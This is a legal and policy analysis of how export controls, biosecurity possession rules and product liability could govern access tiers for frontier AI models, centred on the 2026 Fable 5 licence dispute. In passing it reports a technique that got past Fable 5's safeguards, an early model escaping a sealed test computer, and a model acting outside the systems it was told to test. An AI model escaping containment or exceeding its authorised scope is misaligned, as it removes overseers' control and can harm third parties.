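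Commerce withdrew the licence requirement for both Anthropic models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to the public the next day. In exchange, Anthropic agreed to tell the government about malicious activity, to search for security risks and deal with them, and to help write standards for later models, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. Noqta (2026) reports that Lutnick warned he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

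Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes what the company did to restore access to the models. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocked Amazon's technique in over 99% of cases but also interrupted more harmless coding work. It promised the government early access to major new models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious ways around those safeguards, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of these measures resemble the reporting and testing duties that a frontier AI law might impose, but Anthropic agreed to them in a negotiation, and that agreement doesn't bind other developers.

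In July, BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, explicitly linked the voluntary process to export control. S&P Global (2026) reports that a member of Congress asked him how the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

### Is a hosted answer an export?

Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control. Controlling each one would affect different people when the developer keeps the weights on its own servers.

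| What Commerce might control | Whom it would affect | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Foreign employees who can reach the files | Ordinary users never receive them |
| Dangerous outputs | Foreign users who receive controlled information | Most answers contain none |
| Any access to the model | Every foreign user | BIS had long left remote use of software uncontrolled |

Lutnick's letter named the models themselves, and Anthropic understood it to cover all access. This is the broadest theory and the hardest to reconcile with what BIS had said before. In a 2009 advisory opinion, BIS told a company that renting out computing power over the internet was not in itself an export. A 2011 opinion dealt with foreign administrators working for cloud providers, and one from 2014 dealt with software that customers use remotely. According to Mayer Brown, industry relied widely on all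 three, and they were still on BIS's website when the letter went out. An agency can change its interpretation of a rule, but American courts usually expect it to explain why, and Lutnick gave no reasons for the restrictions.

Using a model may also fall outside the definition of a release. A person who types a question into Fable 5 sees the answer but not the model's weights, code or design. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology.

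Harvard Law Review also compares models with ordinary software. Programmers write human-readable source code and then convert it into object code, which a computer runs. Giving source code to a foreigner in the United States can be a deemed export, but the regulations expressly exclude object code, even though a skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from it to something like the source. A hosted model reveals less than object code does, since the user doesn't receive a file.

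Commerce's best reply is that a competitor can distill a model, by asking it a very large number of questions and training a rival model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese laboratories of doing this to its models. If a competitor can reproduce much of a model's ability this way, keeping the weights in the United States protects less than it seems to. The comparison with object code doesn't fully answer this point, because distillation may work better and cost less than reconstructing source code. But distillation takes many queries, so while it could justify a limit on bulk use, it isn't a reason to treat a single question from a lawyer in Canada as an export.

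Commerce's access theory would also strengthen one of Anthropic's defences. Harvard Law Review suggests that the company could have invoked the exclusion for published software. This looks difficult without the access theory, because Anthropic had never given the public the weights. But if answering a question releases the model, then Anthropic had already released Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people, which begins to look like publication. Anthropic would have had a weaker case for excluding Mythos 5 from control, because only selected partners could use it.

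Controlling outputs is a sounder basis. When a model explains how to build a controlled item, the user plainly receives information, which fits the ordinary meaning of "release". Just Security gives the example of a user in a restricted country who gets an American model to write code for a missile guidance system. The control list already covers some technology for developing software that breaks into computers, with exceptions for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to attacks. But Commerce would have to show that Fable 5 was likely to provide controlled information, which would depend on how well its safeguards worked. This theory could hardly justify banning harmless requests, such as asking the model to summarise a contract.

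Lutnick cited two powers, and there are separate doubts about each. One allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for fearing this, but calls a worldwide requirement on these grounds "without precedent". A letter limited to users linked to those countries would have been easier to defend, but it might still have led to a shutdown because Anthropic could not reliably identify those users either.

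Four members of the House of Representatives, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions on 18 June. The Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026) lists them all. The members asked whether Commerce had followed the notice and interagency procedures for naming an emerging technology, and whether unrestricted models, including open-weight ones, had the same capability. They also asked what Anthropic would have to do to regain access. Kessler partly answered them at a later hearing, saying that Commerce had made its own assessment of the risk and that "is informed" letters did not need the interagency review that licence applications go through.

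### The bill, the lawsuit and the November rule

Congress was already considering the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS clearer authority by extending export controls to foreign persons who use a controlled item remotely over a network. The House passed it 369 to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to The Lobby's *Remote Access Security Act*, and it then went to the Senate's banking committee. The Senate had not passed it by the time of the June letter.

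Critics of the letter argue that Congress would not need to grant BIS this power if BIS already had it. The bill is some evidence for their view, but it is not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt. The Office of Senator Dave McCormick (2025), one of the Senate sponsors, said only that the existing statute does not "explicitly" address remote access. The bill was also aimed mainly at a different problem, Chinese companies renting American chips in foreign data centres.

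*Legion LegalTech v. United States* might have settled whether answering a prompt is an export, but no court ruled on the question. Legion, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. It sued in Washington on 23 June to have the order cancelled, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers under the export control statute and that the model and its outputs were "informational materials", which a separate sanctions law protects. Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, a notice from Legion's own lawyers.

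The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also left open whether remote use is itself an export when it issued *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) in November. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know that it will provide large amounts of computing power to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. This restricts remote use, but the licence requirement still applies to shipping or transferring the chips. The same rule removed the only code that specifically covered model weights, which leaves developers with no general standard for knowing when a model needs a licence.

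### What each tier means for a licence

A developer can export a model without sharing it outside the company. Copying the weights to an office in London is an export. Letting a foreign engineer in California work directly with the weights may be a deemed export, depending on how the law classifies them. The deemed export rule would apply if weights are "technology", which is how BIS classified them when it created code 4E091, but not if they are more like object code. Weights no longer have their own classification code, so foreign staff can usually work with them without a licence unless BIS sends another letter.

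Such a letter could do damage at this tier. Rozenshtein warns that a control on weights alone might exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the security problem that prompted it. Anthropic's foreign employees waited two weeks for their exemption in June. In a longer dispute, a developer might have to divide its research teams by nationality.

**A research-only release** gets limited protection from the fundamental research exclusion, which covers results that researchers are free to publish, because the release terms usually forbid them to publish the weights. Giving a foreign laboratory a copy of the weights is an ordinary export, but on BIS's older view, giving it access through an interface is not. A developer therefore has a legal reason, as well as a security one, to provide access without handing over the weights.

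A restricted release makes a licence requirement much easier to meet. The developer already knows its customers and can ask about their ownership and location, and in June the government was willing to approve a list of them. But vetting also creates duties, because several export rules depend on what the exporter knows, and BIS expects exporters to follow up warning signs instead of avoiding them. A developer that learns during vetting that an applicant works for a foreign military intelligence service can't later claim ignorance, as it might with an anonymous subscriber. Multinational customers complicate licensing further, because a licence for an American bank does not necessarily cover its foreign employees. Lutnick's second letter had to mention them separately.

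A staged release gives the government time to object between stages, which is how the executive order is meant to work. GPT‑5.6 reached its first users this way. The government can approve one stage and still object to the next. A model that needed no licence when 50 companies used it may need one when its developer opens it to foreign customers.

**A public hosted release** needs no licence on the traditional view, as long as the weights stay in the United States. If the developer puts copies on servers abroad to give faster answers, it exports the weights to those countries. The practical risk is a letter like the one Anthropic received. A developer that can't tell foreigners from Americans can comply with such a letter only by shutting everyone out. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to say it may collect users' nationality.

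**An open-weight release** takes the weights outside the regulations. BIS could try to prevent this by sending the developer a letter while the weights are still private. A developer that published anyway would be testing, at its own risk, both the exclusion for published material and the constitutional argument from *Bernstein*. BIS letters also can't stop foreign developers from publishing. According to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, the Chinese company Moonshot released a comparable model under a permissive licence in the same week that Anthropic switched off Fable 5, and its competitor Z.ai published the weights of another a few days later.

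## Biosecurity: duties that begin with possession

Under the US select agent rules, a laboratory owes the government many duties as soon as it holds certain dangerous microbes or toxins, such as Ebola virus, anthrax or ricin, even if it never shares them. An exporter, by contrast, needs a licence only when it transfers something. The select agent rules implement a statute that Congress passed in 2002, after someone posted anthrax spores to journalists and senators. They don't apply to AI models, but they show how a law can bind an organisation that gives no outsider access.

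### What a laboratory owes for holding a pathogen

With few exceptions, nobody may possess, use or transfer a select agent without a certificate of registration, according to eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins* (2005), the government's online text of the rules. A certificate lasts at most three years and covers one location, named agents and specific activities. The laboratory must follow the rules for every agent on its certificate, even one it doesn't currently have.

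The laboratory must appoint a Responsible Official, who has to be physically on site and needs government approval after a security check. Everyone else with access needs approval too. Access includes the ability to gain possession of an agent, so a technician with a freezer key has access even if they never open the freezer.

The laboratory also writes plans for security, biosafety and emergencies, and tests them in drills at least once a year. It keeps a current inventory and records who enters the rooms where it stores or uses the agents. Inspectors may arrive without notice and copy its records. If it discovers a theft or loss, it must immediately tell the regulator and the police, even if it has already recovered the material. It must also report any release that exposes a worker or gets past the primary containment barriers.

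A laboratory that shares nothing avoids only the rules on transfers. The other rules depend mainly on how dangerous the agent is. According to the Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins; Biennial Review* (2012), the government put an agent in Tier 1, the strictest category, if it presented the greatest risk of deliberate misuse with the potential for mass casualties or devastating economic effects. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must assess each person's suitability before granting access and keep monitoring it afterwards. They also need at least three security barriers. Guards or police must be able to arrive within 15 minutes, or the barriers must be strong enough to delay an intruder until they do. For smallpox virus, staff who work unescorted need a Top Secret clearance, and guards must be on site at all times.

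A laboratory can also come to possess an agent by accident. If a hospital laboratory finds one in a patient's sample, it can avoid registration by securing the sample, reporting the find and, normally within seven days, destroying the agent or transferring it to a registered laboratory. An AI developer could be in a similar position if it trained a general-purpose model and discovered only during testing that the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

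### Dual-use research and federal money

The select agent rules control materials, while separate policies cover dual-use research, which people could use for good or harm. These policies work mainly through federal funding. A 2024 policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, required institutions to identify and review risky experiments, with a further government review for work that might create a more dangerous pandemic pathogen.

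The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which suspended federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The order defined this as research that makes an infectious agent or toxin more able to cause disease or to spread. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* notes that the order also called for a strategy on research without federal funding, which earlier policies had not covered.

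The US Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) replaced the 2024 policy on 20 July 2026. It bans federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research and requires an independent body to review proposals that might lead to it. Instead of the old lists, it uses a test based on an experiment's likely results, such as making an agent spread more easily or resist treatment. If a funded experiment unexpectedly appears to meet the definition, the researchers must stop at once and notify the agency within 24 hours. Institutions that break the rules can lose their funding and be barred from new life sciences grants for up to five years. In Infection Control Today's *Can We Prepare for the Next Pandemic Without Studying Dangerous Pathogens?* (2026), infectious disease experts said the restrictions could leave the country less prepared for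 outbreaks.

The policy is still coming into force. Agencies have until January 2027 to issue their own guidance, and the 2025 suspension continues until that guidance and the review body are in place.

An institution that takes any federal money for life sciences must check all its life sciences research, including privately funded projects, and report risky private projects every year. The government strongly encourages institutions without such funding to do the same but does not require it, and according to a footnote, stopping all such research would take legislation. A company without federal life sciences funding could therefore run a risky experiment outside the policy, but it would still have to register if the experiment used a select agent.

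The policy mostly doesn't cover AI developers either. It doesn't prohibit purely computational research, even research that uses models to design new biological agents, unless a foreign country or institution of concern is involved. The restrictions apply once a proposal includes plans to make the agent in a laboratory. The White House science office is to convene a group to monitor AI in biology, which suggests that the government may reconsider the distinction between computational and laboratory work.

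### The H5N1 papers

In 2011 two research teams modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, whose flu infections resemble those of humans. H5N1 rarely infected people, but it had killed about 60% of those known to have caught it. Ron Fouchier's team at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam sent its results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka's team at the University of Wisconsin sent its results to *Nature*.

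The US government had funded both studies. Ehrlich (2014), in *H5N1*, recalls that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns, which led the health department to consult an expert board, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB). Ehrlich, a retired judge, was a member.

On 20 December 2011 the government announced the board's unanimous, non-binding advice that the journals publish the main conclusions but leave out the methods and details that would let someone repeat the experiments. The government also promised a secure way to give those details to people with a legitimate need for them, according to official statements collected in the National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that the journals agreed in principle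 to redact the papers if the government created such a system.

The government never did so for these papers. In February 2012 the World Health Organization (WHO) brought 22 people to Geneva, where they read the full and redacted versions under strict security. Sharing the details selectively would have meant deciding who qualified, which organisation would judge applications and how to send the information securely. The people who needed the details were scattered around the world, and the group saw no practical way to reach them all while keeping the information confidential. National and international laws also made a quick solution harder. Redaction might not have hidden much anyway, because both teams had used well-known methods and a knowledgeable scientist could have worked out what was missing.

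The group agreed that redacting these two papers was not viable because public health officials urgently needed the findings. It did not rule out needing a system for selective sharing in future.

Fouchier and Kawaoka revised their manuscripts, and the board met again at the end of March. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) records that the board unanimously supported publishing Kawaoka's paper in full. It voted 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's data, methods and conclusions once his paper had been revised further. The majority thought the revised papers would not immediately help anyone misuse the research but could help officials watch for dangerous strains. It also feared that withholding them would damage international cooperation on flu. The minority thought Fouchier's paper would still directly help someone misuse the research, and doubted that its benefits would come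 soon.

The health secretary and the director of the National Institutes of Health accepted the board's advice in April, as The Scientist's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Govt* reported. The papers appeared in May and June.

The board reversed itself partly because selective sharing had failed, and it also had revised manuscripts and new evidence, some of it secret. Both the majority and the minority still saw a critical need for controlled access to sensitive research. But the episode shows that such access is hard to set up after the research is finished. Ehrlich argued that reviewers should have considered the risks while the experiments were being designed. The board noted that the work had been under select agent oversight, including inspections, but those possession rules protect samples and don't govern what scientists may publish.

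### The Dutch export licence

The Dutch government tried to control publication through export law. On 7 March 2012 its health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the EU required a permit, according to *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* (2012) from CIDRAP, a University of Minnesota news service. Van der Bruggen's *Gain-of-Function Debate* (2015) reports that officials saw export law as their only instrument. Fouchier could have faced up to six years in prison for publishing without a licence, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest and received the licence on 27 April.

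Erasmus then sued, arguing that the EU rules exempted basic scientific research and information already in the public domain. CIDRAP's *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that a court rejected this argument in September 2013. The court held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", so the work went beyond basic research, and that scientists could not decide for themselves whether an exemption applied.

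An appeals court annulled that ruling in the summer of 2015, but only because Erasmus already had its licence and so had nothing to sue over. The government told parliament that the decision left its export controls intact, according to the official record, Officiële bekendmakingen. Van der Bruggen, who had worked on biosecurity for the Dutch academy of sciences, still thought the legal basis was unclear.

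The dispute also showed that rules based on lists can go out of date. The EU list included highly pathogenic bird flu, but Fouchier pointed out in September 2013 that it didn't include H7N9, a new strain that had already killed 43 people. A list of dangerous AI models would probably go out of date even faster.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

Someone who has a virus's genetic sequence still has to make the virus, and may order the DNA from a company. Gene synthesis screening is meant to catch dangerous orders. The company compares each order with known dangerous sequences, and if it finds a match, it checks who the customer is and why they want the DNA.

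In the United States, this began as voluntary guidance. A 2024 White House framework then required federally funded researchers to buy only from companies that screened orders and customers and reported suspicious requests. The May 2025 executive order required officials to revise or replace the framework within 90 days, but they missed the deadline.

The select agent rules make a version of this duty binding for small quantities of toxins. A laboratory can hold up to 1 milligram of botulinum toxin, for example, without registering. But anyone who transfers such an amount must record the recipient's identity and legitimate need for it, and report any suspicious activity to the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC).

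These suppliers must vet their customers, and doing so gives them no reason to expect lighter treatment elsewhere. Above the exempt amounts, the recipient must also have its own registration, and the government must approve the transfer. The same rules cover DNA or RNA that can produce an infectious select agent virus, so a company that made it would have to register too.

If AI law followed this approach, a developer could not defend weak safeguards by saying it had checked its customers. It might have to screen requests as well as customers, and customers might need government approval to use the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic already reviews applications for its most sensitive cyber access with the US government, but under the company's own rules.

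### AI tools for biology

Researchers use biological design tools, which are AI models trained on data such as DNA or protein sequences, to predict how biological molecules behave or to design new ones. Under managed access, the developer gives more powerful functions only to users it has checked. A developer can also control what the model learns. The Arc Institute, a Californian research organisation, left viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data for its DNA model Evo 2, whose weights it published in 2025.

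Anyone who has the missing data can train an open-weight model on it, so access to data matters most when the weights are public. Over 100 scientists want stricter rules for the sensitive biological data that developers use in training, according to Axios' *OpenAI launches new AI model for life sciences research* (2026). Sorting pathogen data into access levels would apply the graded approach of the select agent rules to information. The H5N1 papers suggest this would work better for new data than for data that laboratories have already shared.

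OpenAI restricted access to an entire model, GPT‑Rosalind, which is designed for biology and drug discovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) announced the model on 16 April, initially for approved business customers in the United States. Early customers included the drug companies Amgen and Moderna. To qualify, an organisation had to be doing legitimate research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and limit access to approved users in a secure environment. OpenAI later opened the programme to eligible organisations worldwide, as announced in *Introducing new capabilities to GPT‑Rosalind* (2026), and took the model out of preview in September.

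By November OpenAI had divided the programme into two levels, described in its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research*. "Discovery" is for everyday work such as analysing data and planning experiments. "Research" is for more advanced biology, and organisations need a separate review to get it. Customers may not pass access on to outsiders, for example by building the model into a product they sell.

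OpenAI's tiered access resembles select agent registration in some ways. Approval covers particular users and uses, and a university's approval doesn't extend to all its departments. But OpenAI monitors Research customers less strictly than Discovery customers, relying more on vetting at the higher level. Laboratories with Tier 1 agents must both vet people before giving them access and monitor them more closely afterwards. OpenAI also writes and enforces its own conditions, so it can relax them when it wants more customers.

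GPT-Rosalind avoids one problem that made selective sharing of the H5N1 papers unworkable. A scientist who read the full papers would have kept that knowledge, but a customer of a hosted model never receives the weights, and OpenAI can end the customer's access. But customers keep the model's answers, which may be what a person planning an attack needs.

### Where the comparison breaks down

An inventory check may reveal that a vial has been stolen, but it can't reveal the theft of model weights, because copying them leaves the original in place. A developer would have to detect the copying itself by monitoring who opened the files and how much data left its servers. Destruction is also harder to prove for weights, because other copies may remain after one is deleted.

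Containment also differs in that a sealed laboratory keeps a virus away from people, while a hosted model is useful only because its answers reach them. The select agent rules define access as holding the material or being able to get hold of it. One set of weights can serve millions of users at once without giving any of them access in that sense. A developer could therefore comply with an AI law that used this definition and still let a customer ask for help with a weapon.

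Pathogens are also easier to define than dangerous models. A laboratory can test whether a sample contains Ebola virus, but a finding that a model is dangerous depends on how well testers probe it, what tools it can use and how much it adds to what people could already find out. The 2026 research policy faces a similar difficulty because it relies on experts to predict the results of an experiment. The select agent rules avoid this by using a list, but the list misses new threats.

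These differences weaken the case for adopting the rules in detail, but not the argument for starting some duties at possession. The ease of copying weights strengthens that argument, because a developer that loses its weights can never be sure it has recovered every copy, while a laboratory that loses a vial may recover it.

### What each tier would owe under a possession rule

Suppose a law applied the same approach to models that passed some test of dangerousness.

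| Access tier | Who would possess the model | What they would owe |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use | The developer | Registration, staff checks, a security plan, inspections and reports of theft or escape |
| Research-only release | The developer, and any researcher who receives the weights | The same duties for each holder, and approval for each transfer |
| Restricted release | The developer and any cloud provider that stores the weights | The same duties as for internal use |
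| Staged release | Depends on the step | The full duties before the first step |
| Public hosted release | The developer and any cloud provider that stores the weights | The same duties as for internal use |
| Open-weight release | Everyone who downloads the weights | Registration of every holder, which would in practice forbid publication |

A developer that kept its model in-house would have nearly all the same duties as one that hosted its model publicly. Anthropic, for example, would have had to register Mythos Preview before its staff began using it, well before the public announcement. When an early version got out of a sealed computer during a test, the escape might have counted as a release, which the company would have had to report at once.

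Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share the same weights, so the same duties would apply to both despite their different safeguards and users. Lawmakers would have to add rules on use to account for either difference, as they did for suppliers of toxins.

Under a possession rule, a university that received the weights would need its own security plan and background checks, so researchers would have a strong reason to prefer hosted access. A large developer could afford these measures more easily than a small laboratory. The rule might therefore concentrate powerful models in a few companies, even though it would not reward those companies for restricting access.

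## Product liability: duties that begin with supply

Under product liability law, a company owes nothing until it supplies its product to someone, however dangerous the product is, whereas a laboratory owes duties under the select agent rules even if it shares nothing. Once the company has supplied the product, a person injured by a defect can claim compensation, in principle without proving that the company was careless. Lawyers usually justify this rule, called strict liability, on the grounds that manufacturers can prevent accidents more easily than customers can, and can spread the cost of the remaining accidents through their prices.

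### Selling, lending and giving away

In the United States, product liability is mainly state law, which judges have built up case by case. Many of them consult the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of the Law of Torts* (1998), a summary of the law with no legal force of its own. Under Section 1, a business that sells or otherwise distributes a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes to people or property. Section 19 defines a product as tangible property that a business distributes for use or consumption. Other things, such as electricity, also count if their supply and use are similar enough to those of tangible property.

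The rule can apply even when the customer pays nothing. Section 20 covers businesses that lease or lend products, and those that give them away to promote the product or some other commercial activity. A free sample of shampoo counts. If a model is a product, a month's free trial would count too, as would the free credits that Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners. The rule doesn't cover someone who sells an old lawnmower to a neighbour, because that person isn't in the business of selling lawnmowers. It probably wouldn't cover a university that posted a model's weights with no commercial aim, but it might well cover Meta, which expected to make money from giving Llama away.

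A company that only uses its own product has neither sold nor distributed it. If a factory builds a press for itself and the press injures a visitor, the visitor must prove negligence or find some other ground for a claim.

Supplying a product only for testing may not count either. In *Armstrong Rubber v. Urquidez* (1978), a driver died when a tyre that Armstrong had sent to a test-track company blew out. The Texas Supreme Court held that strict liability did not apply because the tyre had never reached the consuming public. The same reasoning would help a developer that lets outside researchers use a model only to study it. It would help less if the developer also hoped to win the researchers' employers as customers, and courts in other states need not follow the decision.

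### Defects in a model

A product can be defective in its manufacture, design or warnings. A manufacturing defect is a departure from the intended design, and the company is liable for it however careful it was. One example might be a hosted model that reaches some users without a filter the developer meant to include. A design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product is not reasonably safe without it. Warnings are judged by the same test. Because this test depends on what was reasonable, it is close to negligence in practice.

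A developer that offers two versions of a model gives claimants evidence about its design. Suppose a customer using Mythos 5 accidentally disables a stranger's medical device. The stranger could point to Fable 5, which runs on the same weights with stricter safeguards, as a safer design that Anthropic already sold. Anthropic could reply that those safeguards would stop defenders from doing the work they need the model for, and courts consider whether an alternative would spoil a product's usefulness. But this reply works only if the customers are defenders, so Anthropic's case would depend partly on how carefully it vetted them.

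### Warnings for expert users

Restricting access to vetted users helps a developer most with the duty to warn. In *Johnson v. American Standard* (2008), a trained air-conditioning technician said he had breathed phosgene, a toxic gas that forms when refrigerant gets very hot. The California Supreme Court applied the sophisticated user rule and held that the manufacturer had no duty to warn him about a danger that people with his training should already know.

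The rule covers the known dangers of a trade, and a new model may have dangers that nobody in the trade has encountered. A security specialist knows that exploit code can crash a server, but can't know that a particular model sometimes acts outside the systems it was told to test unless the developer shares its test results. A restricted release may therefore need fewer warnings about hacking but just as many about the model's behavior.

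A supplier can sometimes warn the buyer and leave the buyer to warn everyone else. In *Webb v. Special Electric* (2016), the California Supreme Court allowed this if the buyer is knowledgeable and the supplier actually and reasonably relies on the buyer to pass on the warning. A developer with 50 customers can ask each one how it trains its staff, but would struggle to show the same reliance on a million subscribers.

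Prescription drugs have a similar rule, which the American Law Institute sets out in § 6. A manufacturer normally warns the doctor, known as the learned intermediary, instead of the patient. Section 6 also makes a drug's design harder to challenge, because the design is defective only if informed doctors would not prescribe the drug to any class of patients. Few courts have adopted this test, but it would suit restricted release well, since a model too dangerous for the public could still be the right choice for some group of experts.

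The comparison with doctors is weaker for bystanders. A doctor weighs the risk on behalf of the patient who will bear it, but a security firm using a restricted model decides only for itself and its clients, so nobody weighs the risk on behalf of bystanders.

### What a contract can limit

A developer's contract with a vetted customer can limit the customer's claims for lost profits or damage to its own systems, and courts usually enforce such terms between businesses. But under § 18 of the Restatement, contractual limits generally don't block a product liability claim for personal injury caused by a new product, even if the injured person agreed to them.

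A bystander has not agreed to any terms with the developer. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), the drive shaft fell out of a nearly new car, which then crossed the road and hit another vehicle. The California Supreme Court let the people in the other vehicle rely on strict liability. It reasoned that bystanders need more protection than buyers, who can inspect a product before choosing it. A developer can make its customer promise to reimburse it for such claims, but it still has to pay the bystander if the customer goes bankrupt.

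Strict liability does not usually cover purely financial losses. If a restricted model shuts down a hospital's network, a patient who is harmed may have a claim, but the hospital can't use strict liability to recover its lost income. Strict liability therefore doesn't cover many of the most likely losses from a hacking model, whatever the access tier.

### Whether a chatbot is a product

American courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after they relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms and ate a poisonous mushroom. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher was not strictly liable for the book's content, but suggested that software that fails to do what it was designed to do might be a product.

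The most detailed ruling on a chatbot came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, became attached to a character on the Character.AI app and died by suicide. The company argued that the app was a service. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, ruled that it was a product for claims arising from defects in the app, such as its failure to confirm users' ages, but not for claims arising from ideas or expressions within it.

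A court might find this distinction easier to apply to an AI agent than to a chatbot. When an agent deletes a file or opens a valve, the harm comes from what the software does and doesn't depend on anyone reading or believing its output.

*Garcia* also matters for developers that supply only one company. Conway let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed its own technology and helped to integrate its models into the app. Character Technologies' use of similar technology that Google had made public would not have been enough. By that reasoning, a developer may supply a component by giving a model to even one partner, though not by publishing a research paper.

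Conway also allowed a claim to proceed that Google had knowingly helped Character Technologies do wrong. She noted that Google, unlike Twitter, didn't offer its services to everyone. They were available only to sophisticated customers, and Google had tailored them to this one. Selective access therefore counted against Google. A developer that studies a customer's needs and adapts a model to them will find it harder to deny knowing what the customer was doing.

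These rulings decided only that Garcia's allegations, if true, could support her claims. The case settled before the court could test those allegations, according to Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims*. Mondaq describes whether AI counts as a product as still an open question. That is fair for American law as a whole, although Conway did answer the question for the app's design.

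California may provide the next answer. In February 2026, the state court in San Francisco brought together twelve cases alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and encouraged suicide (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that lawyers filed four more in October and expect them to join the group. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, whose father was still pursuing the case in December (KQED, *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, 2026). The group's official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", doesn't mean that the court has found ChatGPT to be a product.

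One of the California cases is a bystander claim by the estate of Suzanne Adams, whose son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her estate alleges that ChatGPT had encouraged his delusions (The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*). His estate is suing separately in federal court. In April 2026 the judge there refused to halt that suit in favour of the state proceedings, but did not decide whether ChatGPT is a product (Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026)).

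Three suits in Florida concern a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, in which a student killed two people and injured six. According to PPC Land (2026), a victim's widow alleges that the gunman exchanged over 200 messages with ChatGPT and that it told him when the student union was busiest. OpenAI replied that chatbots aren't liable for the criminal use of factual information and that ChatGPT is not a product (Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). Florida's attorney general has also sued the company, and the claims include strict liability for defective design and missing warnings.

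Claimants can avoid the question of whether software is a product by proving negligence. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. But all of these cases concern apps that anyone could use, and no court has yet decided how product liability applies to a model that only vetted customers can access.

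### The EU directive

The EU has settled much of what American courts still dispute. Its *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) expressly includes software in its definition of a product. The preamble adds that software counts whether people install it or use it through the cloud, and that a provider of an AI system counts as a manufacturer (European Union). The directive does not treat information as a product, so European courts may face a version of the mushroom problem.

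The directive applies to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. A correction in May moved that date one day earlier. Member states must write the directive into national law by 9 December, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Models already on the market remain under a 1985 directive that doesn't mention software.

Under product liability law, as under the AI Act, a company places a product on the market when it first supplies the product commercially in the EU, even for free. Supplying a model to a few vetted businesses is enough. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that it never placed the product on the market or put it into service.

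This defence may not cover all internal use. The directive defines putting into service as the first use of a product in the course of a commercial activity, if nobody has placed it on the market before. Its definition of a manufacturer includes a company that develops a product for its own use. A developer that used an unreleased model to run its warehouse in Dublin might therefore be liable to a delivery driver the model injured. Research on the model is further from commercial use, but companies do most of their research for commercial reasons, and the directive doesn't define the boundary between research and commercial activity.

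The EU Product Liability Directive exempts free and open-source software if its developer makes and supplies it outside a commercial activity. Releasing weights free of charge does not by itself meet that condition. IAPP's *EU Product Liability Directive 101* (2024) notes that supplying software in exchange for personal data can count as commercial. A licence that forbids some uses may also mean that the model isn't open-source. The directive also covers digital manufacturing files, such as designs for a 3D printer. In the United States, by contrast, Mannion (2020) had to examine whether Defense Distributed could be liable for defects in a printable pistol whose files it publishes.

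A claimant who presents a plausible case can ask the court to make the developer disclose relevant evidence. The court must keep the disclosure proportionate and can protect trade secrets. If the developer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court must also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or link is likely. These rules matter most for restricted models, because outsiders can't run their own tests on them.

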